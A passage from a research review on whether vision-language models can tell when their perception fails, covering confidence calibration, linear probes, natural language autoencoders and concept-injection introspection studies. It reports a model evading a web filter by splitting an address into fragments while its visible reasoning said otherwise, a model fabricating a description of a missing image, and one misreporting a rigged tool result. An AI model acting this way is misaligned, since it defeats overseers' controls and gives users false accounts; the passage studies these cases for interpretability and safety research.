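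The confidence intervals don't solve this problem. Ferdous computed them by repeatedly drawing 100 answers at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. About 37% of such draws ($0.99^{100}$) leave out the one wrong answer, and the rest contain one or more copies of it. The intervals therefore can't show how the AUROC would have changed with a different error. In two compression conditions, also with one error each, stated confidence reached a perfect AUROC of 1.00. Ferdous discounts those two results because they depend on so few errors, but the same objection applies to the four "robust" ones.

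The conditions with at least five errors are better evidence:

| Condition | Wrong answers | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, strongest | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Resampling, moderate | 5 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Motion blur, strongest | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Glare, moderate | 7 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Resampling, strongest | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Darkness, moderate | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
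| Glare, strongest | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Darkness, severe | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Token probability did better in every row except the last, and the two intervals don't overlap for moderate darkness, the strongest blur or either level of resampling. These results support the main claim for moderate damage, on one set of food photographs. The evidence is thin because the same 100 photographs appear in every condition, so one difficult photograph may cause errors in several rows.

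The prompt may also partly explain the constant confidence, as Ferdous acknowledges. Its worked example read "Confidence: 85", close to the 0.87–0.90 the model stated. Ferdous chose this prompt after a trial on five photographs in which two alternatives produced no usable figures.

Ferdous also tried to correct the stated confidences with temperature scaling, which adjusts them all by a single constant, here fitted on undamaged photographs. The model was underconfident on those photographs, so the correction raised its confidence and cut the calibration error from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe darkness, the same correction increased the error from 0.650 to 0.756, because it also raised confidence in answers that were mostly wrong.

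### A different result one day later

*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), dated a day after the first study, used the same dataset, damage settings and 2-billion-parameter model, but accuracy in severe darkness was 0.60 instead of 0.22. Ferdous doesn't explain the difference, but a change in scoring may be responsible. The second study accepts replies that give only the name of the dish, without the requested answer line. If the first study marked such replies wrong, part of its drop in accuracy was a failure to follow the format. Counting confident, correct replies as errors would also have made token probability look worse than it was.

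The second study included a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, quantized to four bits (its weights were stored with less precision to save memory). The AUROC of its token probability averaged 0.98, compared with 0.80 for the 2-billion version at the same precision. The AUROC of stated confidence rose only from 0.61 to 0.69 with the larger model. In severe darkness, the larger model got 80% right, and its token probability had an AUROC of 0.89. The AUROC of its stated confidence was only between 0.51 and 0.56 at all three levels of darkness.

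Ferdous then set a token-probability threshold for each model so that it would answer 90% of undamaged photographs, and kept that threshold for the damaged ones. In severe darkness, the larger model answered 39% of the photographs and made no errors. The quantized small model answered 48%, and its wrong answers above the threshold were 6% of all photographs. Under the strongest glare, the small model's wrong answers above the threshold were 12% of all photographs. With only about 39 answers in darkness, the larger model's true error rate could still be several percent, but its token probability clearly fell.

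Quantizing the 2-billion-parameter model reduced its accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points but lowered the AUROC of its token probability from 0.95 to 0.80, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the drop in AUROC.

### Fog, water and a blank picture

A larger test found overconfidence in several newer small models. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog or water to 1,000 photographs and asked five models of 2 to 5 billion parameters to identify an object inside a red box from four options. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 0.97 at a visibility of 62.5 meters to 0.74 at 15.6 meters and 0.25, no better than guessing, at 3.9 meters.

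At about 2 meters in fog, all five models were close to guessing, but four of them still had average token probabilities of 0.68–0.84 and stated confidence of 0.61–1.00. Results were similar for a plain gray picture, where Qwen3-VL-2B had a token probability of 0.82 and stated confidence of 0.90. The fifth model, SmolVLM2, had a token probability that fell with its accuracy, but it was underconfident even in light fog.

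For Qwen3-VL-2B, the AUROC of token probability fell from 0.98 in light fog to 0.53 in the thickest. The 0.53 alone doesn't show that the signal failed, because once a picture contains no information about the object, right answers are lucky guesses that no signal can tell from wrong ones. In that case, a good signal would drop to about 0.25 for every answer.

When Fauzan and Surya added "if the image is too unclear to be sure, give a low number" to the confidence request, Qwen3-VL-2B's stated confidence still averaged 0.96 on the pictures with the thickest fog, where its accuracy was 0.22.

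Offering another answer option helped much more. The four confident models chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" for 85–97% of the questions at 7.8 meters in fog. The exact words mattered for Qwen3-VL-2B, which chose a plain "I don't know" only 53% of the time. The type of question mattered even more. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object was a bus, the same four models chose the "unclear" option at most 10% of the time at that distance, and in the thickest fog they almost always answered "No". SmolVLM2 chose "unclear" for 96% of the identification questions even with clear pictures, so its choice is useless as a warning.

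### Proprietary models

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not know*, tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on pictures with noise, blur or compression. On most tasks, the models' stated confidence stayed high as their accuracy fell. For example, GPT-4V correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence, but after the researchers added noise to the picture, it reported nothing unusual with the same confidence. The question sets were small (36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks) because the researchers checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

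The models sometimes refused to answer, especially when the pictures were badly damaged. GPT-4V refused more often than the other two on blurred pictures and was the best calibrated. Part of that advantage may come from the scoring, which left out refusals, so a model that refused the hardest questions was graded on easier ones. The models tended to notice heavy blur, but they sometimes mistook noise for the dots of a pointillist painting.

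Later models are better calibrated on undamaged pictures, at least in some cases. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary chat models, models that reason in text, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which can also use the image while reasoning. On MMMU-Pro, o3 had a calibration error of 0.047, compared with 0.245 for o1 and 0.321 for GPT-4.1. But o3's error was 0.242 on MathVista, a set of visual math problems. The form of the input also had a large effect on some models. When the researchers presented the same problems as pictures instead of text, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's error rose from 0.200 to 0.431.

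These figures measure calibration, not discrimination, so they don't show whether o3 can identify its own errors. Xuan and colleagues also propose a two-step prompt, in which the model first describes the picture and rates its confidence in the description, then answers the question. On the same problems, this lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's calibration error from 0.431 to 0.365, but accuracy also rose by 3.3 percentage points. For an overconfident model, that accuracy gain alone could account for half of the drop in calibration error.

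Token probability can be uninformative in large models too. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) corrupts some of the inputs in questions that combine several media. Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, while its average confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. When models reasoned step by step before answering, confidence stayed at or near 100% at every level of damage in six of the eight models with available probabilities.

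In the most recent study, *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) showed 27 open and six proprietary models three example questions with damaged pictures and asked each model how many of 100 similar questions it would get right. For blur, 23 of 25 open models predicted too large a drop in accuracy. These models evidently associate blur with errors, even if their confidence in individual answers doesn't reflect it. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted their drops in accuracy from blur, noise, compression and hidden objects much better than the open models. Their predictions were almost as accurate as assuming the average drop of other models.

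In that test, GPT-6.1 Terra was asked about groups of questions, so the result doesn't show whether it would lower its confidence in a single answer about a blurred photograph. Kim and Moon also examined token probability at lower resolutions, in 16 open models. After they removed the performance loss shared by all models, token probability correlated weakly (0.23) with how much more or less each model's performance dropped than the others'. The correlation for the models' own predictions was 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

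### Why a model can be sure of a misreading

One possible explanation is that information about the damage to the image is lost before the language model begins to answer. Suppose the encoder turns a blurred 8 into vectors very similar to those of a sharp 3. Nothing in those vectors then shows the later layers that the digit was blurred. Token probability would be high because it measures how likely each word is given those vectors, and the model would have no better evidence for its stated confidence.

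The simplest form of this hypothesis can't explain the results in thick fog. The models that chose "too unclear" must have had some trace of the damage in the layers that produce the answer. Wang and Nalisnick's *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025) found a similar effect. Models that could answer "unknown" did so more often as noise increased, and their other answers were more accurate. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a model trained to request image restoration. In one example, the model wrote that the characters on a blurred sign were unreadable, asked for a restored picture and then read "NO PARKING".

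A forced choice can hide a model's tendency to answer that a picture is too unclear. Suppose a model gives "too unclear" a probability of 0.90, "bus" 0.08 and the three other objects 0.02 together. If the "too unclear" option is removed and the remaining probabilities keep their proportions, "bus" gets $0.08/0.10=0.80$. This token probability shows only that the model rates "bus" as more likely than the other three objects, not whether the picture is readable. This fits what Fauzan and Surya observed on gray pictures, where Qwen3-VL-2B chose "too unclear" 85% of the time when that option was available and had an average token probability of 0.82 when it wasn't.

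The upstream explanation remains plausible for subtler damage, such as one blurred digit on an otherwise sharp receipt. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found something similar with ambiguous pictures. They selected pictures about which Qwen2.5-VL had given wrong answers and measured how strongly the image vectors pointed to particular words. When the vectors pointed strongly, the model's answers varied little across repeated samples. The answers varied more when the picture was changed slightly, so resampling alone had hidden the ambiguity.

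A rival explanation is that the answer never depended on the lost detail. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that three models often kept the same answer through seven levels of blur. If a model guesses from the question or the general scene, losing the detail should not lower its confidence. This explains why confidence stays high when the answer stays the same, but it works less well when blur changes the answer and the model is just as confident in the new one.

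Three kinds of experiment could help decide between these explanations:

- Researchers could train probes to detect unreadable details and test them on new kinds of damage, first at the encoder and then at each later layer. Failure at the encoder would support upstream loss, while success at every layer would show that the trace survives and the confidence ignores it.
- They could find the difference between a model's activations for clear and damaged pictures and add it to the activations for a clear one. If confidence fell while the answer stayed the same, the later layers would be able to use the trace.
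- They could state in the prompt that the relevant detail is unreadable. If confidence then fell to the right level, the model had lacked only the information about the damage.

### When to check the picture first

A separate quality check can measure a picture's brightness, sharpness or resolution before the model processes it, and prompt for a new one if necessary. Ferdous recommends such a check wherever severe darkness is likely, even with the larger model. The check is most useful when damage affects the whole picture and taking another is easy. It can also inspect the original file before any shrinking, and doesn't require token probabilities.

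A quality check that is too strict discards correct answers. In severe darkness, the 7-billion-parameter model was right on 80 of every 100 photographs. Rejecting all of them would lose those 80 correct answers, while the token-probability threshold kept 39 of them and accepted no wrong answers. The threshold is the better choice when developers have tested it on the kind of damage they expect and a new picture is hard to get. The quality check is safer when a model stays confident even as its accuracy falls to the level of guessing, or when stated confidence is the only available signal.

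Developers also need to test models on images damaged badly enough to cause failures. Fauzan and Surya calculated that the five fog levels in ImageNet-C, a standard robustness benchmark, correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 meters. All five models stayed within five percentage points of their normal accuracy in that range, and accuracy collapsed only at much shorter visibilities. Developers who relied on the benchmark alone could set a limit that is far too strict or conclude that they need no limit.

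The right limit also depends on the question. A dark photograph may show whether a room is empty but be too dark for reading a label. A check of the whole picture would miss a smudge over a single digit, so for small details the system must first find the relevant part of the picture.

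## Signs of doubt inside the model that its answer omits

In an automated test, Claude Mythos 5 received a question about an image, but only a placeholder where the image should have been. Its answer described the missing image in detail and showed no confusion. The model's *System Card* (June 2026) reports that Anthropic examined this answer with a tool that translates activations into words, and the tool's output repeatedly described the model as fabricating. Extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning first, was off, so the answer was the only text in which the model could have disclosed this.

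If the tool is right, a signal of unreliability existed inside the model and did not reach its words. But this is a single transcript, and it says nothing about how often this happens. Anthropic had a Claude-based investigator search transcripts that were already under suspicion for places where the activations and the text disagreed. (Fabrication itself isn't rare. In Anthropic's missing-reference test, Mythos 5 invented the missing material 18% of the time, three times as often as Mythos Preview.)

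### Translating activations into words

The tool is a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation vector $h$ and writes a short description $z$. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction $R(z)$:

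$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$$

Nothing in this formula rewards true descriptions. To keep them readable, the researchers first train both models on Claude's summaries of the passages that produced the activations. An independent test, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, suggests that the main training that follows does little to make the descriptions true. It compared an NLA trained in the normal way for Qwen2.5-7B with one that started from deliberately false summaries. The second explained 68% of the variance in the activations, nearly as much as the first (70%), although 99.3% of its claims about the text were false. Even in the normal NLA, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) similarly found that training made the descriptions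 more useful for predicting a model's behavior but also added unsupported details.

Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 does better, though its accuracy depends on the type of claim. About 64% of its claims about the theme of a text are true, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that claims are more likely to be true if they recur across neighboring tokens. The claim about Mythos 5 deserves some weight by both standards, because fabrication is a theme and it recurred. But these standards come from claims about the text, which anyone can check, and nobody has a set of correct answers for claims about what a model was registering.

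A verbalizer could also produce sensible descriptions just by restating nearby text, which researchers call text inversion. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers some evidence that verbalizers do more. In a test on 12 models trained to hint at a secret word without ever using it, the descriptions included the word at 14–27% of positions. However, the verbalizers may have inferred the word from the hints.

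The same doubt applies to Mythos 5. Its activations may have carried only the facts that there was a placeholder and that the text was describing a picture. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, and it could have inferred from these facts that the description was fabricated, even if Mythos 5 never made that judgment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a verbalizer is less able to make such inferences because it sees one vector and not the whole conversation. Anthropic warns in the system card that NLAs can hallucinate, and that their output alone shows which concepts the model associates with its situation, not that the model is reasoning about them or acting on them.

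In another case from the same card, the model's actions support the NLA's reading. Mythos 5's instructions forbade direct internet access, and a filter blocked its first attempt to fetch a web page. The model then wrote the address in fragments to get past the filter. Its visible reasoning described a check of whether the network was reachable, but the NLA described a trick to bypass the filter. The model would have had no reason to split the address unless the filter had played a part in its computation. The image case lacks this support because nothing in the answer depends on the image being absent.

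### How a linear probe works

An NLA's description can cover anything, which makes it useful for suggesting hypotheses but hard to score. A linear probe tests for one thing chosen in advance, so researchers can count its mistakes, and it can also be more accurate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early system of the same kind as an NLA, whose descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations better than that system did.

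Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations reveal that an image is a placeholder. They run the model on many prompts, half with real images and half with placeholders. For each prompt they save the activation vector $a$ at one layer and one position, often the last token before the answer, and label it 1 for a placeholder or 0 for a real image. The probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability:

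$$\hat y=\sigma(w\cdot a+b),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Training adjusts only the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$, not the model. The researchers then score the probe on prompts it hasn't seen, usually by AUROC. The probe can only add up weighted numbers, so if it succeeds, the activations contain the property in a simple form.

A high score can still be misleading. If the placeholders came with shorter questions, the probe could succeed by detecting question length. Careful researchers keep near-copies of training prompts out of the test set, test the probe on kinds of cases absent from its training data, and compare it with a classifier that uses only the words. If they try dozens of layers and report the best, they also need fresh data for the final score, because the best of many results is partly luck.

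Even a perfect probe does not show that the model uses what the probe reads. In a toy model, suppose the activation is two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, where $a_2$ is 1 for a placeholder and 0 for a real image, and the model describes a picture with probability $\sigma(a_1)$. A probe that reads $a_2$ can always tell a placeholder from a real image, but changing $a_2$ alone would not change the model's behavior, because no later step uses it.

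To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to intervene. In steering, they add a direction $d$ to the activations while the model writes,

$$a\;\rightarrow\;a+\alpha d$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and check whether the answer changes. In the toy model, adding to $a_2$ would change nothing. Steering has limits too. A strong push can produce behavior that the model's normal activations never would, and a push that fails may simply have used the wrong direction.

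Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a test in a different case. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA's description to say "penalty" instead of "reward", converted both versions back into activations and added the difference at a single token. Odd answers became more common, and adding a random direction had a smaller effect. This is evidence that the model's answers depended on what the NLA had described. Anthropic reports no comparable test for the fabricated image.

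### Probes for mirages

A model might also ignore an image that is present and answer as it would have without one. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tested whether activations reveal this. An answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, so they asked each question with and without its image and labeled the answers by a rule of thumb. They called the answer given with the image a mirage if it agreed with the other answer and used similar words, and genuine if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. They left out the remaining cases.

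These labels are noisy. If a model guesses "no fracture" without the X-ray, then correctly reads the X-ray as showing no fracture and says so in similar words, the rule would label the correct reading a mirage.

To prevent the probes from simply recognizing topics, Ben-Levi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times. They kept questions for which one phrasing led to a mirage and another to a genuine answer, so that both members of a pair shared an image and nearly the same wording. They trained the probes on these pairs and compared them with a classifier that read only the text of the responses. The table gives accuracy for probes on the main activations of each layer, where chance is 50%:

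| Model | Benchmark | Text classifier | Linear probe | Probe on the difference between runs with and without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD (radiology) | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MedXpertQA (medicine) | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
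| Qwen3-VL-32B | MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

The linear probe beat the text classifier in every row, by 1 to 13 percentage points, so the activations probably contain information that the wording does not. This result depended on the matched pairs. When the researchers trained on all labeled examples instead, the text classifier beat the linear probe on every benchmark.

The much stronger results in the last column may be partly circular. The activations include those for the model's response, and an answer counts as genuine only if the response without the image was a refusal. A probe given activations from both runs could therefore score well by detecting refusals.

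Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. On some questions the model answers from clues in the text, while on others it forms something like a false image internally. They measured how much the text of a question changed the log-probability Ovis gave the right answer. It rose by 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA but fell by 0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the probes did best. They take this as a sign that false images are more common on VQA-RAD, but present the idea as a hypothesis and did not test it by intervening.

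Neither cause requires the model to detect that it is making something up. These probes separate answers that resemble the model's guesses from answers that don't, and the model's activations could reflect that difference without containing any judgment about whether an answer is made up.

### An error that the activations reveal

Labels are cleaner in arithmetic because researchers can plant the errors themselves. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small text-only models math problems of two to four steps. In some problems they replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, such as a value that was off by one, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. They trained probes to tell the corrupted problems from the clean ones.

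The best probe for each of five models and settings had an AUROC above 0.98. Probes trained on four types of error also detected the fifth, always with an AUROC above 0.91. Yet the four ordinary models never hedged in 258 responses each, and the fifth setting, a Qwen model that reasons before answering, hedged only about 2% of the time. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the models almost always gave extreme values, and their answers were wrong about equally often at either extreme.

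Much of this signal may have come from surface features of the prompt, even though it looks like knowledge that the models left out of their answers. A probe reached an AUROC of about 0.91 when Goel and colleagues gave it the average of the vectors that enter the first layer. Those vectors represent only the words and digits of the prompt, because the model has not yet computed anything. For instance, a problem built from round numbers often has a round answer, and adding one would make it no longer round. For the last token alone, the AUROC was at chance before the first layer and rose by about 0.4 after it. That layer may have checked the arithmetic or gathered the same surface clues from earlier tokens.

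The probes also failed to predict which errors would cause a wrong final answer. Their AUROC for this on corrupted problems was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is chance. The test was hard to pass because a failure counted only if the model could solve the clean version, and the ordinary models solved just 23–31% of the clean problems. Most of the "non-failures" were therefore problems that the model would have got wrong even without the error.

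Goel and colleagues also had the model redo the previous step whenever the probe detected an error. This reduced the share of corrupted problems in which the probe detected an error from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve. They conclude that the probe can read the signal, but say they haven't shown that the models' answers depend on it. The signal could be like $a_2$ in the toy model.

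### Comparing a real image with a black one

A probe can be useful without explaining a model's behavior, as long as it predicts errors better than the model's own words do. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe for five open vision-language models. It reads the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model begins to answer, and estimates the probability that the answer will be right.

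During training, the researchers ran each question twice, once with its image and once with a black rectangle of the same size. If the model's answer to the real image was right, the probe had to give the real image a higher confidence than the black one by at least a margin $\gamma$. Otherwise it received a penalty of

$$\max\big(0,\;\gamma-(\hat p_{\text{real}}-\hat p_{\text{black}})\big)$$

If the margin is 0.2, confidences of 0.8 for the real image and 0.7 for the black one give a penalty of 0.1. If the confidence for the black one falls to 0.5, the penalty disappears. The penalty is meant to train the probe to assign low confidence to activations that look as if the image contributed nothing. After training, the probe needs only the real image.

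Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained the probe on 20,000 everyday visual questions and tested it on about 30,000 questions from seven sets, including medical images and financial charts. Its AUROC averaged 0.786 across the five models. A plain probe of the same kind, without the black images, reached 0.766. Removing the comparison from the full method caused a larger drop, to 0.753, but the plain probe is the fairer baseline because the researchers tuned it separately with the same effort.

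The comparison with black images thus adds about 0.02 to the AUROC. The probes outperform the models' stated confidence by a much larger margin. When the researchers asked the models in a second query how confident they were, the AUROC was only 0.656.

That gap doesn't mean the models withheld what the probe found. The probe learned from thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while the models had no such feedback before stating their confidence. The probe may have learned which kinds of questions a model tends to get wrong. A separate program might learn the same from the questions and images alone, but none of the seven comparison methods was such a program.

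The score is also only an indirect measure of whether an answer depends on the image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call the difference between the two activations a proxy. An image can change a model's activations without supplying the evidence for its answer.

### X-rays with the wrong report

*Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the idea of hidden knowledge. It tested four open vision-language models on chest X-rays paired with written reports. Some reports belonged to the X-ray and others contradicted it, for example by calling an abnormal chest normal. The models had to say whether the image supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. None of them ever answered "contradicts" for a mismatched report.

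Linear probes nevertheless separated matched from mismatched pairs with AUROCs of 0.638 to 0.654. For InternVL2-8B, the model the researchers studied most closely, the probe's 0.638 was only slightly better than the 0.595 of BiomedCLIP, a medical version of the image-text matcher CLIP. The probe results are therefore weak evidence that the models detect the contradiction and conceal it.

Eldagla and colleagues then tried to draw out a hidden verdict from InternVL2-8B. They computed the difference between its average activations for mismatched and matched pairs, then added that difference to its activations at increasing strengths. "Contradicts" stayed at 0% at every strength. At the highest, "supports" fell from 89.8% to 83.1% and "inconclusive" rose from 8.5% to 16.9%. Removing the "inconclusive" option didn't help much either. The model chose "contradicts" for 3.0% of normal X-rays with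 abnormal reports and for none of the abnormal X-rays with normal reports, compared with 1.3% of correctly matched pairs.

They conclude that the models register the conflict as uncertainty. Even that may be too generous, because the numbers of X-rays allow a simpler explanation of the probe's score. The 738 X-rays appear to consist of 257 normal and 481 abnormal ones. With their true reports, 481 of the reports are abnormal. With the mismatched reports, 481 are normal. A classifier that ignored the X-ray and called every normal report a mismatch would be right for 481 of 738 pairs in each group:

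$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{481}{738}+\tfrac{481}{738}\right)\approx 0.652$$

That is about what the four probes achieved, so they may have detected only whether the report described a healthy chest. The steering direction would have the same flaw, since it also comes from the difference between the two groups. If so, its failure is weak evidence for or against a hidden verdict. Eldagla and colleagues list a text-only comparison as future work, along with a check of whether the models can do the task at all.

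### Withheld, unused or too weak

A model whose answer expresses no doubt may have formed a judgment about its own perception and left it out. Its activations may instead contain clear information that no later step turns into a judgment, or the signal may be too weak to support one. Training the model to be more forthcoming could help in the first case, but it can't reveal a judgment the model never formed. If the signal is too weak, the model needs better perception.

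These explanations make different predictions:

| Test | Judgment withheld | Clear signal, unused | Signal too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a probe with text-only and outside classifiers | Probe clearly better | Probe clearly better | Probe little or no better |
| Ask the model directly | Correct verdict | Correct verdict possible | Verdict near chance |
| Strengthen the signal by steering, without asking | Verdict appears in the answer | Answer doesn't change | Unreliable changes or more hedging |

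The steering test needs a control, because a failure could otherwise be due to the method. Researchers should first show that the same method brings out the verdict in an easy case, such as a chest X-ray paired with a report about a broken leg.

Direct questions are easier to try, but they can't show whether a model made a judgment and left it out of its answer or never used the information it had. In the test by Miah and colleagues, Opus 4.8 rejected most invalid images only when they also asked it to classify the image, so its input contained enough information to judge them correctly. But the request may have prompted a judgment the model would not otherwise have made. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the same concern about follow-up questions, which let a model draw new inferences from the whole conversation.

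The timing of a signal can help show whether a model planned to deceive. In one case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Opus 4.6 use a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 as if the tool had returned it. The NLA's output referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers therefore think that the model registered the discrepancy as it wrote and had not planned to deceive.

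The same check would be useful for the fabricated image. If signs of fabrication were already present at the last token before the description, Mythos 5 would have had the information it needed to say that it saw no image. If they appeared only after the first invented details, the model may have been recognizing its own text as fiction, and could have corrected the description but not avoided starting it.

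## Detecting a concept planted in the model's own activations

Nobody knows what Mythos 5 registered when it described the missing image. Researchers can know the correct answer if they change a model's activations themselves and then ask the model about the change. In the usual version, concept injection, they add the activation pattern for a concept such as "bread" and ask whether the model detects an injected thought.

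### What counts as introspection

Whether a correct answer shows introspection depends on how introspection is defined. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose an undemanding definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause it. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. They don't count this description as introspection because Gemini was most likely imitating accounts by human writers.

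They accept a second case, which concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. A model has no direct access to this setting. When they asked Gemini to estimate its own temperature, it described its recent replies as consistent and focused and correctly concluded that the temperature was low. The setting was causally linked to the report because it had influenced the replies on which the report was based.

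Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is like showing a thermometer to someone who has just woken up. The person can say correctly whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer. They therefore require privileged access, meaning that the process must be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The temperature reports fail this requirement. Four models from OpenAI and Google nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging that of other models.

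Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions:

- **Accuracy:** the description of the internal state is true.
- **Grounding:** the description depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- **Internality:** the influence runs inside the model and not through text it has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model internally represents the fact that it is in this state, and the report draws on that representation.

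Gemini's temperature estimate fails the third condition. The fourth is the hardest to test. Suppose researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that make it say "love". The model may begin its answer with "I am thinking about" and continue with "love" because that is now the most probable word. The sentence would be true even though the model had no representation of the thought as its own. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether there is an injected thought, because the concept "love" doesn't by itself lead the model to answer "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that such an answer is still only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

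### How concept injection works

To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave a Claude model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations $h$ just before the reply, and subtracted the average for $N$ other words:

$$v_{\text{bread}}=h_{\text{bread}}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{w}h_w$$

The subtraction removes what all such requests have in common. In the experiment, Lindsey tells the model in the prompt that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so on some trials, then asks whether it detects one. On injection trials, Lindsey adds a multiple of the vector at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. Control trials use the same prompt without the injection.

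A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent and reported an injection before naming the concept. The order matters because a model that named the concept first could infer the injection from its own words. In one trial, the model denied any injection, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and then changed its answer.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the newest of the nine models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. The other production models succeeded less often, and their success rates had little relation to their general ability. No production model reported an injection in 100 control trials, though the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals gave many false alarms.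 Base models, which have not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also gave quite a few and did no better than chance.

In many of the failures, the concept affected the model, but the model did not report it correctly. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the concept could dominate the reply. After an injection of "dust", one model reported a faint speck of dust, as if it were perceiving one.

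Lindsey also tested whether the vectors simply make a model say "yes". Injecting them during unrelated questions whose answer was "no" did not produce more "yes" answers. To test whether Opus 4.1 reported an injection just to have a reason to mention the concept, Lindsey used a new prompt that invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. Removing the explanation of the experiment mattered much more. When the prompt asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept.

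Another experiment used prompts that didn't mention injected thoughts. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 for the word that came to mind after a sentence, but wrote the model's reply himself, for example "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. If he had injected "bread" into its activations for the earlier sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason for it. The same injection after the forced reply had no such effect. The model's judgment therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on the text, and a researcher could make that judgment wrong by changing those activations.

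### Why models answer "no" by default

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 500 concepts to study how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. They found features, which they call gates, that promote the answer "No" when the model is asked whether it detects an injection, unless the gates are suppressed. Features in earlier layers respond to disturbances in the activations and suppress the gates. Naming the concept relies mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, so a model can detect an injection without being able to name the concept.

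The features respond to more than a single "yes" direction. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model often detected and injected the difference between the two vectors, then injected the same difference with its sign reversed. If detection depended on one direction, the model could detect at most one of the two injections. It detected both for 23% of the pairs.

The later training had a large effect on both detection and false alarms:

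| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Chat model | 10.8% | 0% |
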